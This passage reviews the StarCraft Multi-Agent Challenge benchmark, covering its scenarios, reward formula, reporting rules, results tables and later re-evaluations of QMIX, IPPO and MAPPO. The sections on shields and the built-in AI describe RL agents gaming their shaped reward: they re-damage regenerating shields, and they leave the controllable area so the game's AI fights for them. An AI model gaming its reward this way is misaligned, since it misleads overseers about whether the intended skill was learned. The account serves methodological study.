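The 5m battle was easier than 3m for a script in Brood War but harder for one in StarCraft II, so no fixed correction could convert scores from one game to the other. With a full view of the map, the Brood War script won 98 per cent of 5m battles, as Foerster and colleagues reported, and 74 per cent of 3m battles. With the same view, the StarCraft II script won 60 per cent of 5m battles and 76 per cent of 3m battles.

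Much of this may be due to the scripts. The Brood War script used focus fire, while the StarCraft II script had each unit attack the closest enemy until that enemy died, so units in two facing lines would tend to pair off. Since the marines and the built-in AI changed too, one cannot tell from the scores how much each difference mattered.

A learner's win rate means little without the script's win rate in the same set-up. A team that wins 80 per cent of 5m battles is 18 points behind the full-view script in Brood War but 20 points ahead of it in StarCraft II, so putting both results in one table would suggest that the two teams were equally good. Running the same learner in both games could have helped. The Oxford group did use independent Q-learning with five marines in each game, but its 2017 paper on experience replay gave no absolute win rates.

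Test conditions changed even within StarCraft II. When Rashid and colleagues reported script results for SMAC in 2020, three of its battles had the same armies as in 2018, but the script's win rates were different. They rose from 82 to 90 per cent with two stalkers and three zealots and from 70 to 81 per cent with the colossus, but fell from 45 to 42 per cent with three stalkers and five zealots. The newer script sent the whole team against one enemy at a time, and the researchers had raised the built-in AI's difficulty from "medium" to "very difficult".

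## The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge of 2019

Rashid and colleagues had built their 2018 battles to test one method. In February 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues released a larger set for anyone to use, with fixed maps, free code and rules for reporting results. Nearly all of the team worked at Oxford, and it included the lead developers of COMA and QMIX, two leading methods that the test would be used to rank.

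The first release of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) had 22 scenarios, each a fixed battle set-up. The final version of the paper, from December 2019, reports results on 14. It drops nine of the original scenarios, seven of which QMIX won at least 95 per cent of the time, and adds 1c3s5z, whose armies come from the 2018 battles.

### Fourteen battles

Most scenario names list the armies. The letters stand for marines (m), stalkers (s), zealots (z), colossi (c), zerglings (zg), hydralisks (h, ranged Zerg units) and spine crawlers (sc, Zerg defensive structures). MMM2 is named for its medivacs (flying healers), marauders (heavier Terran infantry) and marines.

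| Scenario | Allied units | Enemy units | Actions per agent | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | the same | 11 | symmetric |
| 3s5z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | the same | 14 | symmetric |
| 1c3s5z | 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | the same | 15 | symmetric |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 marines | 6 marines | 12 | asymmetric |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 marines | 11 marines | 17 | asymmetric |
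| 27m_vs_30m | 27 marines | 30 marines | 36 | asymmetric |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | 15 | asymmetric |
| MMM2 | 1 medivac, 2 marauders, 7 marines | 1 medivac, 3 marauders, 8 marines | 18 | asymmetric |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 stalkers | 1 spine crawler | 7 | micro-trick: alternating fire |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 stalkers | 5 zealots | 11 | micro-trick: kiting |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 hydralisks | 8 zealots | 14 | micro-trick: focus fire |
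| bane_vs_bane | 20 zerglings, 4 banelings | the same | 30 | micro-trick: positioning |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 colossi | 64 zerglings | 70 | micro-trick: positioning |
| corridor | 6 zealots | 24 zerglings | 30 | micro-trick: wall off |

In the symmetric scenarios, the armies are equal and the enemy's only weakness is its fixed script. In the asymmetric scenarios, the enemy has the larger army, so the team must fight better than the enemy to win. Each micro-trick scenario requires a particular manoeuvre. Samvelyan and colleagues took some of the ideas for these scenarios from StarCraft Master, a set of challenge missions Blizzard made for human players.

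On the corridor map, six zealots face 24 zerglings, which soon surround them if they fight in the open. The solution is to walk to a narrow passage and block it, so that only a few zerglings can attack at once. All six zealots have to take part, since any gap lets the zerglings through, and they have to be in position before the fighting starts, when the agents have not yet earned any reward.

In 3s_vs_5z, five zealots will overrun three stalkers that stand still and fire. The stalkers have to kite them for the whole battle.

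In the 2c_vs_64zg scenario, two colossi face 64 zerglings. The map has a cliff, which colossi can climb but zerglings have to go around. A good team uses the cliff to delay the zerglings and kill as many as possible before they close in. Each colossus has 64 attack actions, one per zergling, so its agent has far more options to evaluate than in any other scenario.

### What an agent receives

As in the 2018 battles, every agent has a sight range of 9 and a shooting range of 6, regardless of its unit's ranges in the ordinary game. The maps measure 32 by 32, according to Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), who rebuilt the suite without the StarCraft II engine in *SMAClite*. An agent can therefore see at most about a quarter of the map.

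Michalski and colleagues describe the inputs in enough detail to count them. In 5m_vs_6m, an agent receives 55 numbers at each step:

- four that indicate whether it can move north, south, east or west
- five for each of the six enemies: whether it can attack that enemy, the distance, the relative position in two coordinates, and the enemy's health
- five for each of the four teammates: a 1 if the teammate is visible, then distance, two coordinates and health
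- one for its own health

If a unit is dead or out of sight, all its numbers are zero. Observations also include shields in scenarios with Protoss units, and unit types in scenarios with mixed armies. Observations in the earlier tests of COMA and QMIX did not include health.

The full state, available only during training, has 98 numbers in the same scenario. It contains each allied marine's health, weapon cooldown and position on the map, each enemy's health and position, and every agent's last action. An agent's observation includes neither its position on the map nor its cooldown, so a kiting stalker has to remember when it last fired.

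SMAC can also give agents the last actions of visible teammates and the height and walkability of the surrounding terrain. Samvelyan and colleagues left these features out of their experiments, so a zealot looking for the passage on the corridor map could detect walls only by checking which of its four moves were available.

### What an agent can do

An agent has six basic actions and one attack action per enemy, so the number of actions ranges from 7 in 2s_vs_1sc to 70 in 2c_vs_64zg. An agent can attack only enemies within its shooting range. Medivacs have actions for healing teammates instead of attacking enemies.

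At each step, SMAC lists the actions available to each agent, and the program stops with an error if an agent chooses any other. Agents therefore don't have to learn that shooting at an enemy out of range is useless. Each enemy also has the same number for every agent, which makes conventions such as "shoot the lowest-numbered enemy in range" easy to represent, although agents with different enemies in range may choose different targets.

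As in the 2018 battles, allied units do not fire back on their own. To achieve this, Samvelyan and colleagues copied the units in the game's map editor and changed the copies' "Default Acquire Level" from "Offensive" to "Passive" and their "Response" from "Acquire" to "No Response". They left the enemy units unchanged.

The built-in AI plays at level 7, "very difficult", and sends its units towards the agents' starting point at the beginning of each battle. Running out of time still counts as a defeat. Restarting the game after every battle would be slow, so SMAC sends a debugging command that kills the remaining units. A trigger in the map then returns both armies to their original places at full health.

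### How much a losing team earns

SMAC's default reward uses the same points as the 2018 battles. It is a shaped reward, which pays for progress towards a win as well as for the win itself. In each step, the team receives

r = 20 × (D + 10K + 200W) / (D_max + 10n + 200)

where D is the number of hit points and shield points the enemies lose in that step, K is the number of enemies killed, and W is 1 if the team wins in that step and 0 otherwise. D_max is the enemies' total hit points and shield points at the start, and n is the number of enemies. Dividing by the maximum number of points and multiplying by 20 puts all scenarios on roughly the same scale.

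The six enemy marines in 5m_vs_6m have 45 hit points each, or 270 in total. Killing all six adds 60 points and winning adds 200, so the maximum is 530 points. The table shows what a team earns over a whole battle, assuming in the first two rows that it damages only the marines it kills.

| Result | Points | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kills two marines and loses | 110 | 4.2 |
| Kills five marines and loses | 275 | 10.4 |
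| Kills five, leaves the sixth with 3 hit points, and loses | 317 | 12.0 |
| Wins | 530 | 20.0 |

Teams with very different win rates can earn almost the same average reward. A team that kills five marines in every battle but never wins averages 10.4, while a team that wins 40 per cent of its battles and kills only two marines in each of the others averages 10.5.

The gap in scaled reward between a narrow loss and a win shrinks as the enemy army grows, because the bonus for winning stays at 200 points. In 27m_vs_30m, the maximum is 1,350 + 300 + 200 = 1,850 points. A team that kills 29 of the 30 marines and then loses earns at least 1,595 points, or 17.2 out of 20 after scaling.

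SMAC also offers a sparse reward, which gives +1 for a win, −1 for a defeat and nothing during the battle. This matches the win rate exactly but gives an untrained team almost no guidance. In 5m_vs_6m, such a team loses nearly every battle, so it gets the same −1 whether it killed four marines or none. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes learning from wins and losses alone as "prohibitively hard in most tasks".

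As in 2018, the default reward also ignores the team's own losses. *UneVEn* (2020) argues that SMAC's designers left out a penalty for these losses with QMIX in mind. Such a penalty can recreate the problem from the payoff game, where QMIX's agents avoided the best action because they would lose 12 points if only one of them chose it. A marine that advances alone gets hurt, so agents may learn to hang back even when a joint attack would win. When *UneVEn*'s experiments gave allied and enemy losses equal weight, some scenarios became very hard for VDN and QMIX, although a penalty half as large made little difference. Leaving out the penalty doesn't affect how SMAC counts wins, but it makes the battles easier to learn for methods like QMIX, which came from the same group as SMAC.

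### Rules for reporting a result

Samvelyan and colleagues set rules so that laboratories could compare win rates. Researchers must not edit the maps or change the enemy's difficulty, the time limits or the number of game steps between decisions. They may use the full game state and share observations between agents during training, but during testing each agent must act only on its own history of observations and actions.

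The main result is the win rate in test battles, plotted against the number of training steps. Agents do not explore at random in test battles. The researchers recommend repeating the training, for example more than ten times, and plotting the median with the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. They also ask for the total number of training steps and the number of battles run in parallel, and suggest reporting the hardware and training time.

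SMAC's options let researchers add or remove features from the observations and change the reward, although Samvelyan and colleagues strongly discourage tuning the reward separately for each scenario. Two papers can therefore follow the rules and still give their agents different information. In the corridor scenario, for example, one paper's agents might observe the height and walkability of the ground while another's do not.

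Results from the first release show why a single training run is not enough to judge a method. QMIX's 12 runs in 5m_vs_6m ended with win rates from 25 to 91 per cent, with a median of 58. In MMM2, its median was 0, but its best run reached 87. The median is a good guide to a typical run, but a method with a low median may still sometimes find a winning strategy.

### The results

The final table gives median win rates in per cent for QMIX, VDN, IQL and COMA. The figures for the script, which sends the whole team against one enemy at a time, are averages over 1,000 battles.

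| Scenario | QMIX | VDN | IQL | COMA | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 99 | 97 | 75 | 43 | 90 |
| 3s5z | 97 | 84 | 10 | 1 | 42 |
| 1c3s5z | 97 | 91 | 21 | 31 | 81 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 70 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 97 | 97 | 34 | 7 | 12 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 87 | 91 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
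| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | 85 | 94 | 99 | 64 | 43 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 58 | 21 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| corridor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

QMIX's average over the 14 scenarios is 65 per cent, compared with 53 for VDN, 31 for IQL, 19 for the script and 17.5 for COMA. Nearly all of QMIX's lead over VDN comes from MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg. The two methods are within a few points in most of the other scenarios, and VDN does better in bane_vs_bane and 3s_vs_5z. IQL, the simplest learner, has the highest score in bane_vs_bane. In the first release, the IQL agents in that scenario learned to send in the banelings first and the zerglings only after the explosions.

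The script wins no battles in nine of the 14 scenarios. SMAC was therefore a clear improvement on the early Brood War battles, in which "attack the closest enemy" could win most of the time. But the script's failure in a scenario does not show that winning requires sophisticated teamwork. In 2s_vs_1sc, the script wins no battles, while all four learning methods win at least 98 per cent. Focusing fire on a single spine crawler is easy, but the stalkers also have to take turns drawing its attacks, which the script doesn't do.

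COMA does worse than the script in 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and 10m_vs_11m, although Samvelyan and colleagues had included it as one of two state-of-the-art methods, along with QMIX.

A larger army can make a one-unit disadvantage less serious. VDN and QMIX both win 97 per cent of battles with ten marines against eleven, but only 70 per cent with five against six. In the first release, some of QMIX's ten marines were still getting into position when the enemy arrived. Samvelyan and colleagues thought the team could still win despite this because the armies were closer in relative size.

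### The same method, months apart

The first release and the final version give different scores for methods with the same names. The table compares the median win rates for QMIX and IQL in five scenarios.

| Scenario | QMIX, first release | QMIX, final | IQL, first release | IQL, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 100 | 99 | 39 | 75 |
| 3s5z | 16 | 97 | 0 | 10 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 31 | 87 | 0 | 45 |
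| 2c_vs_64zg | 62 | 58 | 56 | 7 |
| MMM2 | 0 | 69 | 0 | 0 |

Samvelyan and colleagues note that they added a layer to QMIX's hypernetworks, which set the weights for combining the agents' values. That may explain some of QMIX's improvement, but not the changes in IQL, which has no such networks. IQL's win rate nearly doubled in 2s3z and fell from 56 to 7 per cent in 2c_vs_64zg, so something else must have changed as well. The two tables also summarise the runs differently, the first by win rates after 10 million steps of training and the final one by the best median from the last 250,000 steps.

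The first release had sorted the scenarios into "easy", "hard" and "super hard" by how well QMIX did. QMIX won the easy ones more than 95 per cent of the time and made little or no progress on the super hard ones. A scenario's label therefore depended on the version of QMIX as much as on the battle. 3s5z was labelled "hard" when QMIX won it 16 per cent of the time, but by December QMIX was winning it more than 95 per cent of the time, which would have made it "easy".

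### Memory and exploration

The agents in these experiments used recurrent networks. To test whether the agents needed memory, Samvelyan and colleagues also trained QMIX with feed-forward networks, which have none. The table gives median win rates over 12 runs in three scenarios from the first release.

| Scenario | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 10 | 100 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 85 | 100 |
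| so_many_banelings | 100 | 100 |

Memory was almost essential against the spine crawler. An agent's observation does not include its own cooldown or which stalker the crawler is attacking, and both would help the stalkers take turns. In so_many_banelings, seven zealots have to spread out so that 32 exploding banelings cannot hit several of them at once. To do this, the zealots may need only the current positions of nearby teammates. Agents in SMAC always have a limited view, but how much memory helps them depends on the battle.

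Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that exploration was the main obstacle in corridor. Their methods explored by choosing random actions and had no mechanism for seeking out unfamiliar situations. Before the zerglings arrive, each zealot can stop or move in one of four directions. If all six choose at random, the chance that they step towards the passage together is 1 in 15,625 (5⁶), and they may need several such steps.

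Fighting in the open, by contrast, earns a reward immediately. Killing 24 zerglings earns 240 points in bonuses, more than the 200 for winning. The agents therefore learned only to do as much damage as they could before they died. QMIX won only 1 per cent of battles in the final results.

This explanation fits what the agents did, but the researchers did not test it by adding a method designed for exploration. They had also suggested that better exploration would help in 3s5z, where QMIX's zealots failed to protect the stalkers. QMIX later reached 97 per cent there, and the only relevant change they mention is the extra layer. Poor exploration may have been part of the problem, but a network that was hard to train could also have produced the earlier low score.

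### Letting the shields grow back

During SMAC's development, some agents learned to earn rewards in ways the designers had not intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by learning systems, includes accounts of this by two of the designers.

Samvelyan describes battles against Protoss units, whose shields recover if nobody hits them for a while. The reward counted damage to shields as well as to hit points, so the agents let a weakened enemy's shields recover instead of killing it, then shot them down again, earning the same reward a second time.

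Under SMAC's default reward, agents in 3s_vs_5z can gain a lot by letting the zealots' shields recover and then removing them again. A zealot has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, so damage to five zealots is worth 750 points. Kills add 50 and winning adds 200, for an intended maximum of 1,000 points, or 20 after scaling. Removing all five shields a second time earns another 250 points, or 5 after scaling, while the bonus for winning is worth only 4. Stalkers that have learned to kite can also stay out of reach while the shields recover.

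Dharna and colleagues report that SMAC's designers patched the exploit, but don't explain how. The patch cannot have removed the extra reward entirely, because in 2023 Michalski and colleagues still noted that a team's total could exceed 20 when health and shields regenerate. An average above 20 against Protoss enemies therefore isn't a reliable sign of unusually good play.

### Letting the game's AI do the fighting

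Foerster described a different exploit, which appeared in the first experiments without a shaped reward. The reward rose during training, so the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents were leaving the area where the simulator let them command their units. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over the units and fought the battle for the agents.

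This was a sensible way to maximise the reward. In the Brood War experiments of 2016, the built-in AI won 81 per cent of battles against sixteen marines when it controlled fifteen and received no orders. Agents at the start of training fight much worse than that, and running away is far easier to learn than focus fire.

The designers changed how the environment handled its boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Ordinary units would fire back at an attacker even if their agents had learned nothing, and SMAC prevents this milder version of the same problem by making its units passive.

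Both accounts are recollections from years later, without training curves or scenario names, and they don't show how often the agents used either exploit or how much reward it earned. Still, they show that a reward curve can rise because the agents have found behaviour that earns more reward, whether or not it is the skill the researchers wanted to teach.

The win rate would help to reveal the shield exploit. If the reward keeps rising while the team wins no more often, the agents are probably earning points for something other than winning. The win rate would not reveal the other exploit, because those teams did win more battles. Without a shaped reward, the reward depended only on winning and losing, so it would rise together with the win rate. The researchers discovered the problem by watching what the agents did. SMAC can save replays of test battles, which anyone can open in StarCraft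 II to check how a team wins.

### Why other researchers adopted it

SMAC gave researchers in cooperative learning a shared set of difficult tasks, which the field had lacked. Earlier environments tested only parts of the problem. In Keepaway soccer, for example, agents kept a ball away from opponents, but adding players did not make the task much harder because most of them needed little coordination. Rashid and colleagues described SMAC as one of the first benchmarks to combine a limited view, up to 27 learning agents, many possible actions, long sequences of decisions and an enemy whose behaviour varied between battles.

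Researchers could also start using SMAC without building much themselves. Samvelyan and colleagues released PyMARL, a free software framework built on PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, with working versions of IQL, VDN, COMA and QMIX. PyMARL keeps the parts of each method separate, so someone with a new way to combine the agents' values could replace QMIX's mixing network, keep the rest of the code and compare the result with the four existing methods. The game was free too. WhiRL's *SMAC*, the Oxford laboratory's page for the code, notes that even the Starter Edition of StarCraft II works.

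The range of difficulty made the suite useful at different stages of a project. Samvelyan and colleagues recommended 3m for finding bugs and choosing settings, much as Atari researchers use Pong. Researchers could then test a new method on 2s3z or 5m_vs_6m, while scenarios such as corridor and 6h_vs_8z left plenty of room for improvement.

A win rate is also easy to understand and compare, even when researchers train with different rewards. The documentation for DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, describes a version of SMAC that scores a battle by subtracting damage taken from damage dealt, then adding 20 points per kill and 200 for winning. A perfect battle in 5m_vs_6m would earn 590 points on that scale, compared with 530 before scaling in the original, so the two versions' reward totals can't be compared directly.

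*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* called SMAC a standard benchmark in 2021. Michalski and colleagues complained that using it required a download of about 3.7 gigabytes, a complicated installation and a full commercial game running in the background, even though the battles never use most of the game's features. Anyone who wanted to add a scenario also had to learn Blizzard's map editor.

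## How tuning and simple methods changed the rankings, 2020 to 2026

SMAC's 2019 results seemed to favour methods that learn one value for the whole team. QMIX had an average win rate of 65 per cent over the 14 scenarios, compared with 53 for VDN and 31 for independent Q-learning. Within two years, using the same armies and maps, researchers had trained independent learners that won most battles in scenarios where QMIX had won almost none, and had brought plain VDN close to QMIX's level. Much of the gain came from a standard single-agent algorithm, longer training and better settings.

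### Limiting each update

The algorithm is PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation. Like COMA, it trains a policy and a critic. PPO uses each batch of battles for several updates, so it needs a safeguard against moving too far on the same evidence. Let r be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than the critic predicted. PPO maximises the average of

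min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" replaces any r outside the two limits with the nearer limit. Suppose a marine shot the first enemy with probability 0.5 and the shot turned out well. If ε is 0.2, raising that probability to 0.6 improves the objective, but going beyond 0.6 adds nothing. If the shot turned out badly, the incentive to make it rarer ends at 0.4.

This could be especially useful in a team, where each agent's learning problem shifts whenever its teammates change their behavior. But the limit applies to each agent separately, so if five marines each make their chosen action 1.2 times as likely, their joint action becomes 1.2⁵ (about 2.5) times as likely.

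### Independent learners win the hardest battles

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested independent PPO (IPPO) on 16 SMAC scenarios. Three of these researchers had helped to create SMAC. In IPPO, all agents share one policy network and one critic network, and the critic evaluates each agent using only that agent's own observations.

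After 10 million training steps, IPPO's median win rate was 80 per cent in corridor, 60 in 6h_vs_8z and 90 in 3s5z_vs_3s6z. In 2019, QMIX had scored 1, 3 and 2 per cent in the same scenarios. IPPO also beat the QMIX runs plotted alongside it in these scenarios.

To find out what made the difference, the researchers removed the clipping, which left an algorithm close to the independent actor-critic that lost to COMA in 2017. It did poorly in all six scenarios they tried. Lowering its learning rate didn't restore the performance, so clipping does more than slow learning down. They suspect that clipping blocks updates that would wreck the team's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

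They also gave the critic the full state of the battle, expecting the extra information to help, but the agents did substantially worse in several hard scenarios. This agreed with another group's figures for a centralised version of PPO, which had won no battles in the corridor scenario.

### What a central critic adds

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) soon overturned that last result. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, they trained MAPPO, a centralised version of PPO, which won every test battle in corridor by their measure.

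MAPPO differs from IPPO only in its critic, which uses the full state instead of one agent's local observations. Agents choose their actions the same way in both. Suppose a marine stands at the edge of a battle that its teammates, out of sight, are about to win. A local critic cannot predict the coming reward, so the marine gets credit for whatever it was doing at the time. A critic with the full state can predict the win, which leaves less of this noise in the advantage.

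The critic's inputs strongly affected performance. SMAC's state description omits which agent the critic is judging, the actions available to that agent and its distances to other units. Yu and colleagues found that a critic given only this description did worse in the harder scenarios, which may explain the earlier failures. Joining all the agents' observations into one list also worked badly, particularly with large teams. Their best version combines the state with the agent's own observation and removes duplicate information.

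Each method was trained six times on 23 scenarios, for up to 10 million steps, and the search for good settings was as large for QMIX as for MAPPO. The table gives median win rates in per cent for the six hardest scenarios from the 2019 suite, with QMIX's 2019 scores for comparison.

| Scenario | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX, 2021 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 76 | 88 | 89 |
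| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 39 | 70 | 94 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 83 | 83 | 84 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 88 | 87 | 91 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
| corridor | 1 | 84 | 98 | 100 |

MAPPO averages 96 per cent over all 14 scenarios of the 2019 suite, IPPO 93 and QMIX 82. MAPPO's central critic thus adds about three points over IPPO, and more than half of that gain comes from one scenario, 27m_vs_30m.

Other choices, such as how to split each batch of experience, made a much bigger difference. Researchers who use PPO for a single robot often split each batch into 32 or 64 parts and update on each part in turn. When Yu and colleagues split theirs into four, MAPPO failed in every scenario they selected for that test. A researcher who kept the usual single-agent settings could have wrongly concluded that PPO didn't work in these battles.

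### QMIX with better settings

QMIX had room to improve as well. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had noticed that newer methods claimed to beat QMIX but also came with different code. They went through the differences one at a time:

- Adam, a different procedure for adjusting the network's weights, raised QMIX's win rate in corridor by 100 percentage points when eight battles ran in parallel.
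- Learning from the rewards of several future steps, instead of relying mostly on the network's own estimate after one step, made training faster. Giving the later steps too much weight made it unstable.
- A replay memory of 5,000 battles worked better than one of 20,000, probably because old battles become misleading as teammates change.
- Reducing the share of random actions over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 added 38 points in 6h_vs_8z. Stretching this to a million steps made learning collapse.
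- Wider networks added 18 points in 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

With settings tuned separately for each scenario, QMIX won at least 90 per cent of battles in all 15 reported scenarios. It won 100 per cent in corridor and 93 per cent in 6h_vs_8z, up from 0 in both before the changes. Samvelyan and colleagues had suspected that corridor needed a better way to explore. The tuned agents still explored by taking random actions, so the network's training must have been a large part of the problem.

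Tuning QMIX separately for each scenario shows how well it can perform, but makes comparisons with less carefully tuned methods unfair. Hu and colleagues therefore searched for one set of settings per method, using only 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and then ran all the methods on nine hard scenarios. QMIX had an average win rate of 94 per cent and VDN 90. Nearly all of the gap came from 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where QMIX won 75 per cent and VDN 43. In 27m_vs_30m, which VDN had never won in 2019, both now scored 100 per cent.

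The more flexible successors to QMIX did no better than QMIX. Hu and colleagues concluded that QMIX's monotonic mixing constraint suits these battles and speeds up learning. Hu, Cui and colleagues later beat QMIX with a method that lacked the constraint but also differed in other ways, so the two studies don't establish whether the constraint helps.

### Nine methods on the same footing

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine existing methods on 25 tasks, five of them from SMAC, whereas the studies above each favoured one method or made a point about one. Papoudakis and colleagues chose every method's StarCraft settings on one scenario, 3s5z, and then trained five runs per task.

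In the five SMAC scenarios, MAPPO had the highest average reward in 2s_vs_1sc and 3s5z, VDN in MMM2, an independent actor-critic in corridor, and independent Q-learning in 3s_vs_5z. COMA was among the weakest methods in most tasks.

In the last of those victories, on 3s_vs_5z, independent Q-learning earned 21.15 points, more than the intended maximum of 20, so its agents must have earned points again for damaging shields that had regenerated. Papoudakis and colleagues report rewards in their main table because the methods optimise reward, but they acknowledge that a higher reward doesn't always mean more wins.

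They also trained the policy-gradient methods other than MADDPG for 40 million steps and the Q-learning methods for 4 million. They did this because Q-learning can reuse stored battles, while PPO and related methods need new ones. This is fair if game steps are easy to generate and computing time is the main constraint, but it gives PPO a large advantage if steps are scarce. Yu and colleagues gave all the methods they tested the same number of steps, and PPO still did well.

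### Do the battles test coordination?

A battle may require coordination even if independent learners match centrally trained ones. The methods differ in how they train agents, but all of them produce agents that act on their own histories. Six zealots that block the passage on the corridor map are coordinating, whether they learned to do it with IPPO or QMIX. IPPO's success shows that a team can learn to coordinate without a critic that receives the full state.

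Theory had suggested that independent learners would struggle to coordinate. If a joint attack pays off only when every agent takes part, an agent that tries it alone is penalized and may learn not to try again. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues confirmed that IPPO fails in this way in a small hunting game. Its strong results in SMAC suggest that this problem rarely arises in those battles.

One proposed explanation is that a battle unfolds over many steps, which turns one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. For example, two marines might face two enemies that each need two more hits. If both marines shoot the same enemy, it dies in the first volley and the other dies in the second. If they split their fire, both enemies die in the second volley. Splitting fire exposes the team to one extra enemy shot, but the team usually gets another chance to coordinate.

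SMAC's default reward, which doesn't penalize a team for its own losses, may also help independent learners. They might struggle under a large penalty, as VDN and QMIX did in *UneVEn*'s experiments.

IPPO's agents may not be fully independent learners, because they share their networks and every marine's experience trains the same policy. With five marines, that policy gets five times as much data as it would from one. Marines in similar positions also tend to act alike, which makes focus fire easier to learn. By Amato's broad definition, sharing networks already counts as centralised training.

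Sharing network parameters improves performance far more than the central critic does. When Yu and colleagues gave each MAPPO agent its own networks, the win rate fell from 89 to 44 per cent in 5m_vs_6m, from 91 to 13 in MMM2 and from 88 to 11 in 6h_vs_8z. They did not report the same test for IPPO, so their results don't show how well PPO agents would do if they shared nothing.

Tuning also complicates the comparison. IPPO's average of 93 per cent is three times what independent Q-learning scored in 2019, although neither method uses a central critic or a team value. The low 2019 score was therefore weak evidence that the scenarios needed centralised training. Similarly, the tie between IPPO and MAPPO in 2021 doesn't rule out that a better centralised method could outperform IPPO.

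In five-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points out of 25 and IPPO averaged 20.8. With two players, both averaged about 24. MAPPO's central critic can therefore help, but it makes little difference in most SMAC scenarios. These results don't settle whether trained agents need to respond to one another at all, which later experiments tested more directly with policies that don't observe the battle.

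### How much of a score is luck

Many of the gaps in these tables are small, and a win rate from 32 test battles is a rough measurement. If a team's true win rate is 70 per cent, the standard error of one evaluation is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 32) ≈ 0.081

or about eight percentage points. Such a team will often score anywhere from 54 to 86 per cent. Averaging five runs brings the error down to 3.6 points, but only if all five learned equally good policies. Even then, two methods would have to differ by about ten points before luck in the test battles became an unlikely explanation.

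The score 96.9 per cent recurs in Yu and colleagues' results because it is 31 wins out of 32 battles. A method that scores 100 per cent may therefore have won only one more battle than a method that scores 96.9.

The final SMAC results of 2019 had another weakness. Samvelyan and colleagues reported each method's best median from the last 250,000 training steps, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose five runs have all levelled off at a true win rate of 70 per cent. If researchers test them with 32 battles every 10,000 steps, they get 25 medians to choose from, and the best will average about 78.5 per cent. The bias shrinks as the true rate approaches 100 per cent. It also favours methods whose performance fluctuates, since these have higher peaks.

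Yu and colleagues instead took the median of each run's last ten evaluations, which avoids picking a peak but doesn't remove the differences between runs. In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MAPPO had a median of 84 per cent with a standard deviation of 34 points over six runs, so at least one run must have gone badly. QMIX had a median of 83 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 points. Someone with time for only one training run would have good reason to choose QMIX there, despite its lower median.

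### One method, many scores

In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed how 75 papers on cooperative learning, published between 2016 and 2022, had tested their methods. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many didn't say how often they had evaluated their agents or how many test battles they had used, and most relied on few training runs.

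QMIX was the most popular method in the survey, and papers reported widely different scores for it in the same scenario. In MMM2, which Gorsane and colleagues examined closely, differences in StarCraft II version and training length explained some of the spread. But papers that matched on both, and on every other detail they mentioned, still reported different scores, so something they left out must have affected the results.

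The studies in this section show the same pattern. The table gives QMIX's win rate in per cent, and a dash means the study did not report that scenario. The last column comes from *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used shorter training.

| Scenario | Samvelyan and colleagues, 2019 | Yu and colleagues, 2021 | Hu and colleagues, before tuning | Hu and colleagues, tuned | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
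|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 69 | 88 | 98 | 100 | 38 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 83 | 3 | 93 | 15 |
| corridor | 1 | 84 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 39 | 56 | 100 | – |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 58 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 84 |

A new method that wins 80 per cent of its games in 3s5z_vs_3s6z could therefore be a large improvement or a step backwards, depending on which version of QMIX its inventors compare it with. They have little incentive to spend weeks tuning the method they hope to beat. Hu and colleagues found similar contradictions among QMIX's successors, two of which beat QMIX in the papers that introduced them but lost to it in a third paper.

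Gorsane and colleagues recommend publishing the code and all settings, and testing separately how much each new component contributes. They also recommend pooling results across scenarios, since few groups can afford dozens of runs in each. One way to put a margin of error on a pooled score is the bootstrap:

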